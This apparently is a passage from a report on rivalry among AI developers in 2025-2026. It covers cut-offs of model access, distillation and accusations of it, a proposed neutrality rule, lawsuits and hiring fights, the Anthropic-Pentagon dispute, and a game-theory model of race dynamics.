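The companies may have been talking about different activities. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which is most of what OpenAI said it had been doing. In that case, they would disagree about whether OpenAI's engineers also used Claude to help build their own products, and neither company published evidence that would settle it. OpenAI released GPT-5 within a week of losing access to Claude, with no visible delay.

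In January 2026 Anthropic went further and blocked xAI, which was not yet part of SpaceX, from using Claude through Cursor, an Anthropic customer. According to a memo in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told the company's engineers on 7 January that Claude had stopped responding because of a new policy, which Cursor said Anthropic was applying to all its major competitors.

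Wu expected his engineers to become less productive for a while. He also wrote that losing access would push xAI to develop its own coding product and models, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. A cut-off can therefore hurt the supplier beyond the lost sales, because it gives the rival a reason to build a replacement.

Anthropic can't fully enforce such a ban, because a rival's engineer using a personal account looks much like any other programmer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company is not perfectly good at stopping other AI companies from using its models internally, according to Brookings.

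### What happened to Cursor after SpaceX bought it?

Three months after xAI lost access to Claude, SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership. SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it a $10 billion break-up fee. In June it chose to buy, and it completed the purchase on 14 August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. A competitor of both Anthropic and OpenAI now owned one of the most popular tools for using their models.

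On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then. Its contract with Cursor contained a change-of-control clause, which lets a supplier cancel for a limited time after a customer gets a new owner. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it chose the longest notice the contract allowed. This came to 76 days, whereas Windsurf had received less than a week.

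OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, which OpenAI described as similar to xAI's own. OpenAI added that it had a greater responsibility to control the use of its forthcoming model, Astra.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". But he said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Musk said he couldn't care less.

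Musk's admission gave OpenAI a real reason for distrust. But neither of OpenAI's examples involved Cursor, which it had worked with for nearly four years and which competes with its own coding tool, Codex. According to an OpenAI help page, the company also planned to let developers keep using its models inside Cursor if they brought their own API key. Those developers would have been bound by OpenAI's ordinary terms but still working in software that SpaceX owned, so the plan would have reduced SpaceX's access to OpenAI's models without ending it.

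Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic promised Cursor more compute after a rival had completed its purchase of the company. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said it would keep increasing the compute that supports Claude in Cursor and was excited about what came next with Cursor at SpaceX, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. A year earlier, Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, a much smaller coding company, because a rival was expected to buy it.

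Between the two decisions, Anthropic had come to rely on SpaceX's data centres. IDC (2026), a market research firm, suggests that Anthropic's support for Cursor may reflect the value of that compute. Cursor's size is another possible explanation, since cutting it off would have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. Anthropic has not explained why it treated the two customers differently. Under either explanation, it treated customers in similar positions according to how much it stood to lose, so small companies have more reason to worry than large ones.

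OpenAI then reversed its decision. It extended Cursor's access when the November deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had most wanted to protect.

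OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). They also did not publish the protections, so outsiders can't judge whether these dealt with the problem OpenAI had described in August.

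Commercial motives may have helped. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wants more revenue before it lists its shares and that SpaceX would like OpenAI as a data centre customer. Neither company has confirmed either guess. If the new protections work, OpenAI could probably have asked for them before giving notice, although its threat to leave may have persuaded SpaceX to accept them.

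### Have other companies done the same?

Musk cut off OpenAI before OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched, he paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's data, which it had been using for training. He said he wanted to know more about OpenAI's governance and how it planned to make money. Although Twitter was supplying data rather than a model, the decision was much the same, because a new owner stopped a sale that helped a company he had fallen out with.

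Meta has used its control of WhatsApp to limit rivals' access to customers. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar general-purpose chatbots from the app's service for businesses, starting on 15 January 2026. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had to leave, while Meta's own assistant stayed. Meta said that the chatbots strained a system it had designed for other purposes, such as customer service. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule while it investigated, and Meta then exempted Italian phone numbers. No regulator intervened in this way for Windsurf or xAI.

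Google's terms give it the same power over companies that use Gemini. Its best-known complaints, like many of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, are about customers who use one model to train another.

### How does distillation work?

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, usually has four steps:

1. A company writes or generates a large number of prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing faults in software.
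2. It sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and stores the answers. If the provider shows any of the model's reasoning, it stores that too.
3. It throws away bad answers. For programming tasks it can run the code and keep only what passes a test.
4. It trains its own model, the "student", to produce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the training software takes each prompt *x* and the teacher's answer *y* and adjusts the student's internal settings, θ, to reduce

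*−log p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)*

where *p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. The quantity falls as that probability rises, so the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a richer method in 2015, in which the student also learns how probable the teacher considered other answers. Outsiders can rarely use it fully, because providers hide most of those probabilities.

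Distillation can be very cheap. In 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $600. But later that year Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs picked up its style much better than its factual accuracy, and improved little on tasks missing from their training examples.

Reasoning models made distillation more useful, because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released several small models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own reasoning model, R1. They did far better at mathematics than the models DeepSeek had started from. DeepSeek was distilling its own work, which is legitimate, and developers routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their large models.

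Unauthorised distillation is hard to detect because each request can look like ordinary work. A request to fix code and explain the fix could come from a programmer, a company comparing models before buying one, or a competitor collecting training data. The competitor can also spread its requests over thousands of accounts or buy access through resellers. Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details, identical timing or many variations on one narrow task.

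Inspecting a finished model also doesn't settle whether its developer distilled a rival's model. Some models call themselves Claude or ChatGPT when asked who they are, which may be a sign of distillation. But the internet is full of chatbot text, and a developer can collect some by accident.

Providers regard distillation as copying because a competitor gets some of the benefit of their research while paying only for API access. US copyright law gives them little help, since it generally doesn't protect machine-written text without human authorship. They rely mainly on their terms of service, which don't bind a company that has never agreed to them, such as one that only finds a million Claude answers on a public website.

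### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model, even though Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

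These figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. That helps explain why Anthropic had to look for links between accounts. It said it traced them through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other companies. It also said it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders could not check who was behind the accounts.

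The evidence that the exchanges were used for training varies considerably among the three companies. DeepSeek is the best known, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Its 150,000 exchanges would be useful for training a model in a particular skill, but a company could also generate that many by testing Claude thoroughly. MiniMax's 13 million are much harder to explain as testing.

The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. Musk did, and accused Anthropic of itself stealing training data on a massive scale. Many critics made the milder point that AI developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and now object when others train on their models' output. Anthropic can answer that its customers agreed to its terms, while the writers had no contract with it. That distinction matters in law but is unlikely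 to satisfy the writers.

Anthropic also gave a safety reason, which is that a student model can learn a teacher's abilities without the safeguards that stop the teacher from helping with, for example, biological weapons. The risk is plausible, since those safeguards often depend on extra training and on filters outside the model. But Anthropic also used the episode to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back some of its competitors.

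That month, Google also described a campaign that had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to draw out its reasoning, and OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models.

Chinese companies are not the only ones that distil rivals' models. Under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models, according to Engadget. He reportedly said that AI companies generally distil one another, though he had accused Anthropic of theft a few months earlier. Musk had an interest in making xAI's conduct look normal, so his testimony is much better evidence about xAI than about other companies.

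In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) attributes the news of this sharing to people familiar with the matter and calls such collaboration rare. The companies want to detect distillation attempts that break their terms of service.

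Sharing is useful because a company that Anthropic blocks can send the same prompts to GPT or Gemini the next day. If Anthropic passes on what it has learned about a network of accounts, the other developers may recognise the network sooner. But if one developer wrongly suspects a legitimate customer, sharing could lead all three to suspect that customer.

The reported effort targets Chinese competitors, although the companies' terms also forbid distillation by American ones. When OpenAI objected to xAI's conduct, it acted alone, through its contract with Cursor.

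### Should the law require equal access?

Ramzanali and Rajan think model providers have too much power over the companies that build on their models. They propose a neutrality rule, similar to the net neutrality rules that stopped broadband companies from favouring some websites over others. A provider could not discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. It would have to apply the same standard to its own applications and those of companies it has invested in.

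For example, OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Under the rule, OpenAI could not give Harvey faster service than it gave a competing legal start-up that bought access on the same terms. It could still charge more for faster service, as long as both companies could buy it.

The paper includes a draft law with more specific bans. A provider could not use confidential information from a customer's application to compete with that customer, or charge customers for switching to another model. It would have to publish its prices and its policy on refusing service. It could still refuse companies controlled by a foreign adversary and act against fraud, illegal activity and security threats.

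Brookings, which supports the rule, thinks the harm is limited for now because customers can switch models. The record partly supports this. Windsurf had Gemini to offer, and Cursor needed OpenAI for only about 5% of its traffic. Brookings also points to cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, estimates an 80% chance that a start-up seeking the firm's money uses a Chinese open model.

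Ramzanali and Rajan reply that competition between models may not protect customers well enough. According to the investment firm Menlo Ventures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of business spending on models in 2025. Even if the leader changes every few months, customers may badly need each leader's model for a short period. A start-up that loses access during that period could fail before a good substitute appears. Windsurf's loss of users shows the danger is real, though the company survived.

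The rule would be hard to apply because it depends on which customers count as "similarly situated". Ramzanali and Rajan write that it would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic could argue that a company about to join OpenAI is in a different position from an independent one, because OpenAI might learn from that company's use of Claude. OpenAI could likewise argue that SpaceX's record makes Cursor different from other customers. If regulators accepted such arguments, the rule would achieve little in the cases that inspired it, but if they rejected them, a developer might have to serve an owner that had already broken the developer's terms.

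Free riding is a related problem. The draft would let Anthropic refuse DeepSeek if a foreign adversary controlled it, but makes no exception for distillation by an American competitor. Breaking a provider's terms of service isn't necessarily illegal activity. A provider could probably ban distillation for everyone, since that would treat all customers alike, but it would still need to be able to refuse customers it suspected of distillation, often on incomplete evidence. Developers would have less reason to spend billions on a new model if they had to sell it to companies that were copying it. The Supreme Court had a similar concern when it limited the duty to deal with rivals.

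The draft allows for security incidents but is less clear about precautions. OpenAI wanted to withhold Astra from Cursor before anybody there had misused it. A developer that releases a dangerous model gradually, starting with the customers it trusts most, also discriminates on purpose. A regulator might find this reasonable, but the developer would have to choose who gets the model before knowing whether the regulator would agree. A general exception for safety would be easy to abuse, though, because a developer could describe almost any competitor as untrustworthy. Requiring the developer to give a written reason and apply the same test to all customers would reduce this abuse.

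The draft would also cause difficulties when compute is scarce, because a provider could not favour its own applications. Anthropic could not slow Claude down for Cursor while keeping Claude Code at full speed. This is the intended effect, but Anthropic would lose some control over the product its own subscribers pay for.

A developer that restricts access because it is short of capacity can also appear to be targeting rivals. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* discusses whether a capacity shortage explains a series of unpopular changes that Anthropic made in the spring of 2026, including bans on some corporate accounts. The changes affected ordinary customers as well as competitors. To tell a shortage from a pretext, a regulator would need data on how the provider divided its capacity, which the draft's published policies would not provide.

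The draft also applies to foundation model providers of any size. A new developer with 1% of the market can't force application companies to accept its terms, so it is hard to see why it needs the same rule as Anthropic. Limiting the rule to the largest providers would solve this, but regulators would then have to decide which providers count as large in a market whose leader changes often.

The FTC could try to issue a neutrality rule without waiting for Congress, though Ramzanali and Rajan expect a court challenge. Developers could also adopt neutrality voluntarily, but the two doubt that developers would do so without political pressure, or that self-regulation would reliably uncover violations. Meanwhile, an application company may be able to negotiate a longer notice period if it is a large enough customer.

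## How do developers treat each other in court, in hiring and when a government turns on one of them?

When OpenAI and SpaceX agreed new terms for Cursor in December 2026, they were still opponents in three lawsuits, all started by Elon Musk or his companies. Developers also compete for staff, and US law leaves them largely free to recruit from each other and forbids them to agree to stop. In early 2026, the US government punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, and Anthropic's rivals had to decide whether to support Anthropic, take its place or do some of both.

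### Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's mission

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024, a year after starting xAI, he sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. He claimed they had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

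After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, under the verdict form, jurors were to skip that question once they found the claims late.

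Musk said he would appeal. A party normally can't appeal until the court has resolved the whole case, so he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. By about mid-October the judge had not granted one, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal.

The remaining claims are about competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting OpenAI's investors from funding competitors and making exclusive deals for technology and compute. In June the judge doubted that these claims could succeed, given the fierce competition in AI, but asked both sides for fuller arguments. OpenAI has countersued, largely over a $97.4 billion takeover bid that Musk led in 2025 and OpenAI calls a sham. MLex (2026) reported that the judge appointed a mediator in July to try to settle everything still open.

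Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI looks like both a defence of a donor's right and pressure on a competitor. A donor has a real interest in what a charity does with his money, and before the trial Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's non-profit arm. But he also ran a competing company, and the court orders he wanted would have removed OpenAI's chief executive and perhaps disrupted its plans to sell shares. OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attempt to "sabotage a competitor".

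Before the trial, the United States District Court, Northern District of California (2026) allowed some questions about Musk's political activities. It considered them relevant if he had tried to use political power to harm competitors such as OpenAI, including over Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. The court was deciding what the jury could hear and did not find that he had tried to do this.

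Musk was more hostile to some rivals than to others. SpaceX agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic during the trial, in which Musk also admitted that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Axios saw the deal partly as a way to hurt Altman. If so, Anthropic benefited from a feud that had little to do with it, and the feud may end while Anthropic still needs chips.

### Did OpenAI steal xAI's secrets?

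Eight engineers and executives left xAI in the summer of 2025, and nearly all went to OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI that September, claiming that OpenAI had hired them to get xAI's source code and other trade secrets.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She thought the evidence might point to theft by some of the employees, but xAI had not alleged that OpenAI encouraged the theft or used what they took, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft*. xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused because xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

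xAI's revised claim eventually came down to one former engineer, Xuechen Li, who gave a presentation to OpenAI while it was recruiting him. xAI said that he had revealed how it trained Grok 4. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, a legal commentary, explains why this failed:

- xAI could not show that OpenAI knew it was hearing secrets. Li had allegedly shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's engineers could have taken the word to refer to his recruitment talks.
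- Even if Li did reveal secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received them. Under the US trade secrets statute, a company acquires a secret unlawfully by actively seeking it, and a job candidate who volunteers one mainly creates legal trouble for himself.

The South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June and called any further attempt "futile". xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July. Appeals of this kind often take more than a year, so a decision before 2027 is unlikely.

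On the day of xAI's notice, OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs. It argued that xAI had "sued OpenAI first and looked for evidence later" (quoted in Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*). Lin denied the request on 30 September. She ruled that xAI's allegations had fallen short but were not objectively specious (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*).

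That ruling counts in xAI's favour, since a judge who had dismissed the case twice still didn't consider it a sham. A company that loses eight people to a competitor in one summer also has good reason to worry about its secrets. But xAI sued OpenAI before it had evidence against OpenAI, and a lawsuit like that can frighten employees who are thinking of leaving. OpenAI said the requested pause was an attempt to "bully" people who had already left. Here too, xAI was probably both protecting a right and applying pressure, partly to its own former staff.

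Apple sued OpenAI in July with more specific allegations. It says an engineer who left for OpenAI kept an Apple laptop, used a flaw in Apple's login system to reach its shared folders and downloaded dozens of confidential files. OpenAI replied that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. If Apple can prove that OpenAI actively took part in obtaining the files, it will have the kind of evidence that xAI lacked.

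### The iPhone case

In August 2025, xAI and X Corp, which runs Musk's social network, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas under antitrust law. ChatGPT was the only chatbot built into the iPhone's software. The plaintiffs claimed that an exclusive deal kept Grok out and gave OpenAI billions of user prompts that rivals needed to grow. They also accused Apple of ranking competing chatbots lower in its App Store, which Apple denied.

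Apple left the case on 14 September 2026, after resolving the claims against it (Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The settlement terms are confidential, so Apple's exit reveals little about who was right. OpenAI has asked the judge to decide the remaining claims in its favour without a trial, arguing that its arrangement with Apple isn't exclusive. Musk's companies answered in October that this is a factual dispute for a jury, according to Koenig (2026), in *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that a trial of three or four days will start on 15 March 2027 unless the judge agrees with OpenAI.

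This is the most conventional of the three cases. In 2024 a federal court found that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default. Being built into hundreds of millions of phones can help a chatbot in a similar way, even if users can install another. But Apple announced in January 2026 that Google's Gemini models would power a new version of Siri, so OpenAI can't have shut rivals out of the iPhone for long, though Grok may still have lost business in the meantime.

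The case also shows how a lawsuit can help a company learn about a rival. X and xAI asked for OpenAI's source code, supposedly to find out whether Apple could have built Grok into the iPhone. A magistrate judge refused in January. In the order, quoted in MacTech's *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk’s ridiculous lawsuit against Apple* (2026), the judge wrote that the code would be "of great interest" to the companies but had no relevance to their claims. The companies could look for evidence in less sensitive places first. Although the underlying complaint looks like a fair use of antitrust law, the request for the code looks more like pressure.

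SpaceXAI is also a defendant in a proposed antitrust class action that AI users have brought against the leading AI companies over their collaboration (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

### Meta's 2025 hiring drive

In June 2025 Meta began assembling a team to work on "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the team. It then recruited from its rivals, hiring four OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, in one day, according to anonymous sources (Fortune (2025)).

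Meta reportedly gave Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, a package worth more than $200 million (Fortune (2025)). Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, agreed to about $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year, according to a *New York Times* report repeated in Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Meta has not published these contracts, and packages of this size usually consist largely of shares that employees receive only if they stay.

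Altman said that Meta had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses. According to *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025), a researcher Meta had recruited disputed this, and it was also disputed at a leaked meeting of Meta's staff. Altman was losing staff at the time and had reason to make Meta's offers look reckless. But the larger reported packages exceed $50 million a year, so he was wrong mainly about the form of the payment.

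OpenAI responded by giving out more stock than its competitors, letting new employees collect their stock sooner and paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Researchers therefore benefited from Meta's recruiting even if they never considered joining the company.

### Departures from Google, and non-compete clauses

A year later, Google was the one losing people. Noam Shazeer, who had jointly led the Gemini project, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict protein shapes, left for Anthropic. Both announcements came in the same week of June 2026 (Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on proteins and later on Gemini, then planned to follow him to Anthropic.

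Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic* cites a 2025 analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as to move the other way. Part of such a gap comes from size, since a larger company has more people to lose. Anthropic could also offer shares that were likely to rise before its listing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that staff move between all the leading laboratories and that Google hires its fair share.

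Google had rehired Shazeer only two years earlier, in 2024, as part of a deal in which it paid to license technology from Character.AI, the company he had founded. The deal valued Character.AI at $2.5 billion. Meta made a similar arrangement with Scale AI. A large company can use such deals to get most of what it wants from a smaller one without buying it outright, and so may avoid a full merger review, but the people it hires this way may still leave.

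Google could delay Jumper's move to Anthropic, though. A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving, and British courts enforce it if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Because of the restrictions on researchers based in the UK, Jumper was unlikely to start at Anthropic until 2027. Models become outdated within months, so a year's delay protects Google's plans quite well, but it also keeps a Nobel laureate from his chosen work.

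California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters, voids non-competes for employees. The rule dates from 1872, and since 2024 it has applied regardless of where the employee signed the contract. Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma also have broad bans, while most other states enforce reasonable clauses. The FTC tried to ban non-competes nationally in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule and the agency stopped defending it in 2025.

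The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology district around Boston, because engineers carried know-how from one company to another. Similar movement between AI developers helps explain why none has stayed ahead for long. A developer may spend years training a researcher who then leaves for a competitor, and in California its main lawful defences are better pay, better work and trade secrets law.

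### Why can't rivals agree to stop poaching?

US antitrust law treats a no-poach agreement, in which employers agree not to hire each other's staff, much like price-fixing. Companies compete to buy labour just as they compete to sell products, and if they stop competing for engineers, the engineers lose the outside offers that push up their pay. When the agreement serves no other purpose, a court can find it illegal without proof that wages fell. Since 2016 the Justice Department has said it may prosecute such agreements as crimes.

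Apple and Google are the best-known example. In 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, complained to his Google counterpart, Eric Schmidt, that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer. Google dismissed the recruiter. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over a network of promises not to cold-call each other's employees, and the companies agreed to stop. Apple, Google, Adobe and Intel later paid $415 million to settle a class action by about 64,000 workers.

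A promise by Meta and OpenAI not to recruit each other's researchers would probably be illegal, even though it might look courteous. The law allows a narrower restriction if it is reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project. For example, two companies whose engineers work together on a data centre might agree not to recruit from that team while the work lasts. The many partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies could justify some clauses of this kind, but not a general agreement not to recruit each other's staff.

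Aggressive hiring can still break the law if a company recruits people just to keep them away from a competitor and has no use for them. Courts rarely find this, and Meta gave its recruits senior jobs working on new models. Its hiring harmed OpenAI, but antitrust law is meant to leave employers exposed to that kind of harm.

### Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) recounts that Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements and mocked OpenAI's decision in Super Bowl commercials that February. The commercials showed chatbot-like characters interrupting personal advice to push products.

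Altman said Anthropic's satirical commercials were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI had promised to keep advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers. He also said that free access matters to people who can't pay for Claude, and complained that Anthropic had blocked OpenAI from its coding product. The commercials were ordinary competition compared with withholding chips or model access. They exaggerated what OpenAI had announced, but they concerned a real difference between the two businesses, and OpenAI could easily respond in public.

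### Did rivals stand by Anthropic against the Pentagon?

That same month Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of War, the new name for the Defense Department. Claude was then the only frontier model available on the military's classified systems. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude for domestic surveillance and for operating current fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use any supplier's AI for "all lawful purposes", arguing that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

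| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic rejects the department's terms. Altman tells OpenAI's staff that the company shares Anthropic's limits |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces that he will designate the company a supply-chain risk. That night Altman announces OpenAI's own contract |
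| 2 March | Altman says that OpenAI is adding limits on domestic surveillance to the contract |
| 9–10 March | Anthropic sues the government. Microsoft and some employees of OpenAI and Google file briefs on its side |

The government had previously used the designation for companies it believed were working with foreign adversaries. Hegseth also declared that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so if they had obeyed that literally, Anthropic would have lost most of its compute and nearly half its sales. The formal designation was narrower, and the three companies said they would keep offering Claude for work unconnected with the department. All three had a financial reason to do so, since they earned money from Anthropic, and Amazon and Google also owned large stakes in it.

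Employees at Google and OpenAI had meanwhile signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to hold to the same limits. They argued that the department was trying to make each company fear that another would give in. Frontier Voices' *Competition* reports that 70 of the signers were from OpenAI and notes that Altman made his deal the same week.

OpenAI said it had kept its limits and found a better way to enforce them. It said the contract barred mass domestic surveillance and barred using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. It would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared OpenAI staff involved. It also said the government should offer the same terms to every developer and should not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

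Critics replied that OpenAI had accepted the phrase Anthropic refused, "all lawful purposes", and that many of its limits repeated existing laws, which the government interprets for itself. OpenAI answered that the contract held the department to those laws as they stood at signing, even if they were later relaxed. OpenAI published only extracts of the contract, so outsiders can't check how the clauses interact. Altman later conceded that the deal was rushed and looked opportunistic. The terms added on 2 March, which ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, suggest that the critics had found a gap in the original contract.

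OpenAI's contract probably weakened Anthropic's position, because the department could now punish one leading developer and still use another. But OpenAI could not have protected Anthropic by refusing, because xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard a few days earlier, and Google reportedly followed in April. Each company also had to decide alone, since competitors that jointly refuse to serve a customer can break antitrust law.

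Microsoft's brief was the clearest help Anthropic got from a competitor, although Microsoft was also protecting its own business as a military contractor that sold Claude. The employees signed their brief as individuals. They stood to gain less from Anthropic's survival than their employers did from its lost contracts, so their support is better evidence of solidarity than Microsoft's.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September, and that the decision still stood in mid-November. It also reports that a California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (The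 Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

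## Why would a developer that wants to slow down keep racing?

A developer that slows down to make its models safer may lose the lead to its rivals, and the danger from their models remains. Researchers call the resulting pressure to go faster, or to spend less on safety, "race dynamics". This pressure can keep a developer racing even if its leaders would prefer everyone to slow down. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it held to its limits in the dispute with the Pentagon, because the department could still turn to OpenAI and xAI.

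### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each must go either fast or carefully. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it wins 80% of the time. But each developer that goes fast independently has a chance *h* of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

A developer's expected winnings are its chance of the prize, times 100, times the chance that there is no catastrophe:

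| | Rival goes carefully | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Going carefully | 50 | 20(1 − *h*) |
| Going fast | 80(1 − *h*) | 50(1 − *h*)² |

If *h* = 15%, a developer facing a careful rival expects 80 × 0.85 = 68 from going fast and 50 from going carefully. Facing a fast rival, it expects 50 × 0.85² = 36 from going fast and 20 × 0.85 = 17 from going carefully. Going fast is better whatever the rival does, so both go fast. Each then expects 36 instead of the 50 it would expect if both were careful, and the chance of a catastrophe is 28%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

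A promise from the rival doesn't help, because a developer that was certain its rival would be careful would have even more to gain by going fast. A penalty would help. With a penalty of 20, charged in advance, going fast would yield 48 against a careful rival and 16 against a fast one, so care would be the better choice in both cases.

If the danger is high enough, going fast is no longer the better choice. Against a careful rival, going fast beats being careful only if 80(1 − *h*) is more than 50, which requires *h* to be below 37.5%. Against a fast rival, 50(1 − *h*)² must be more than 20(1 − *h*), which requires *h* to be below 60%.

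| Danger added by each fast developer | A developer's best choice | What it takes for both to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| Below 37.5% | Go fast, whatever the rival does | A penalty or a binding rule |
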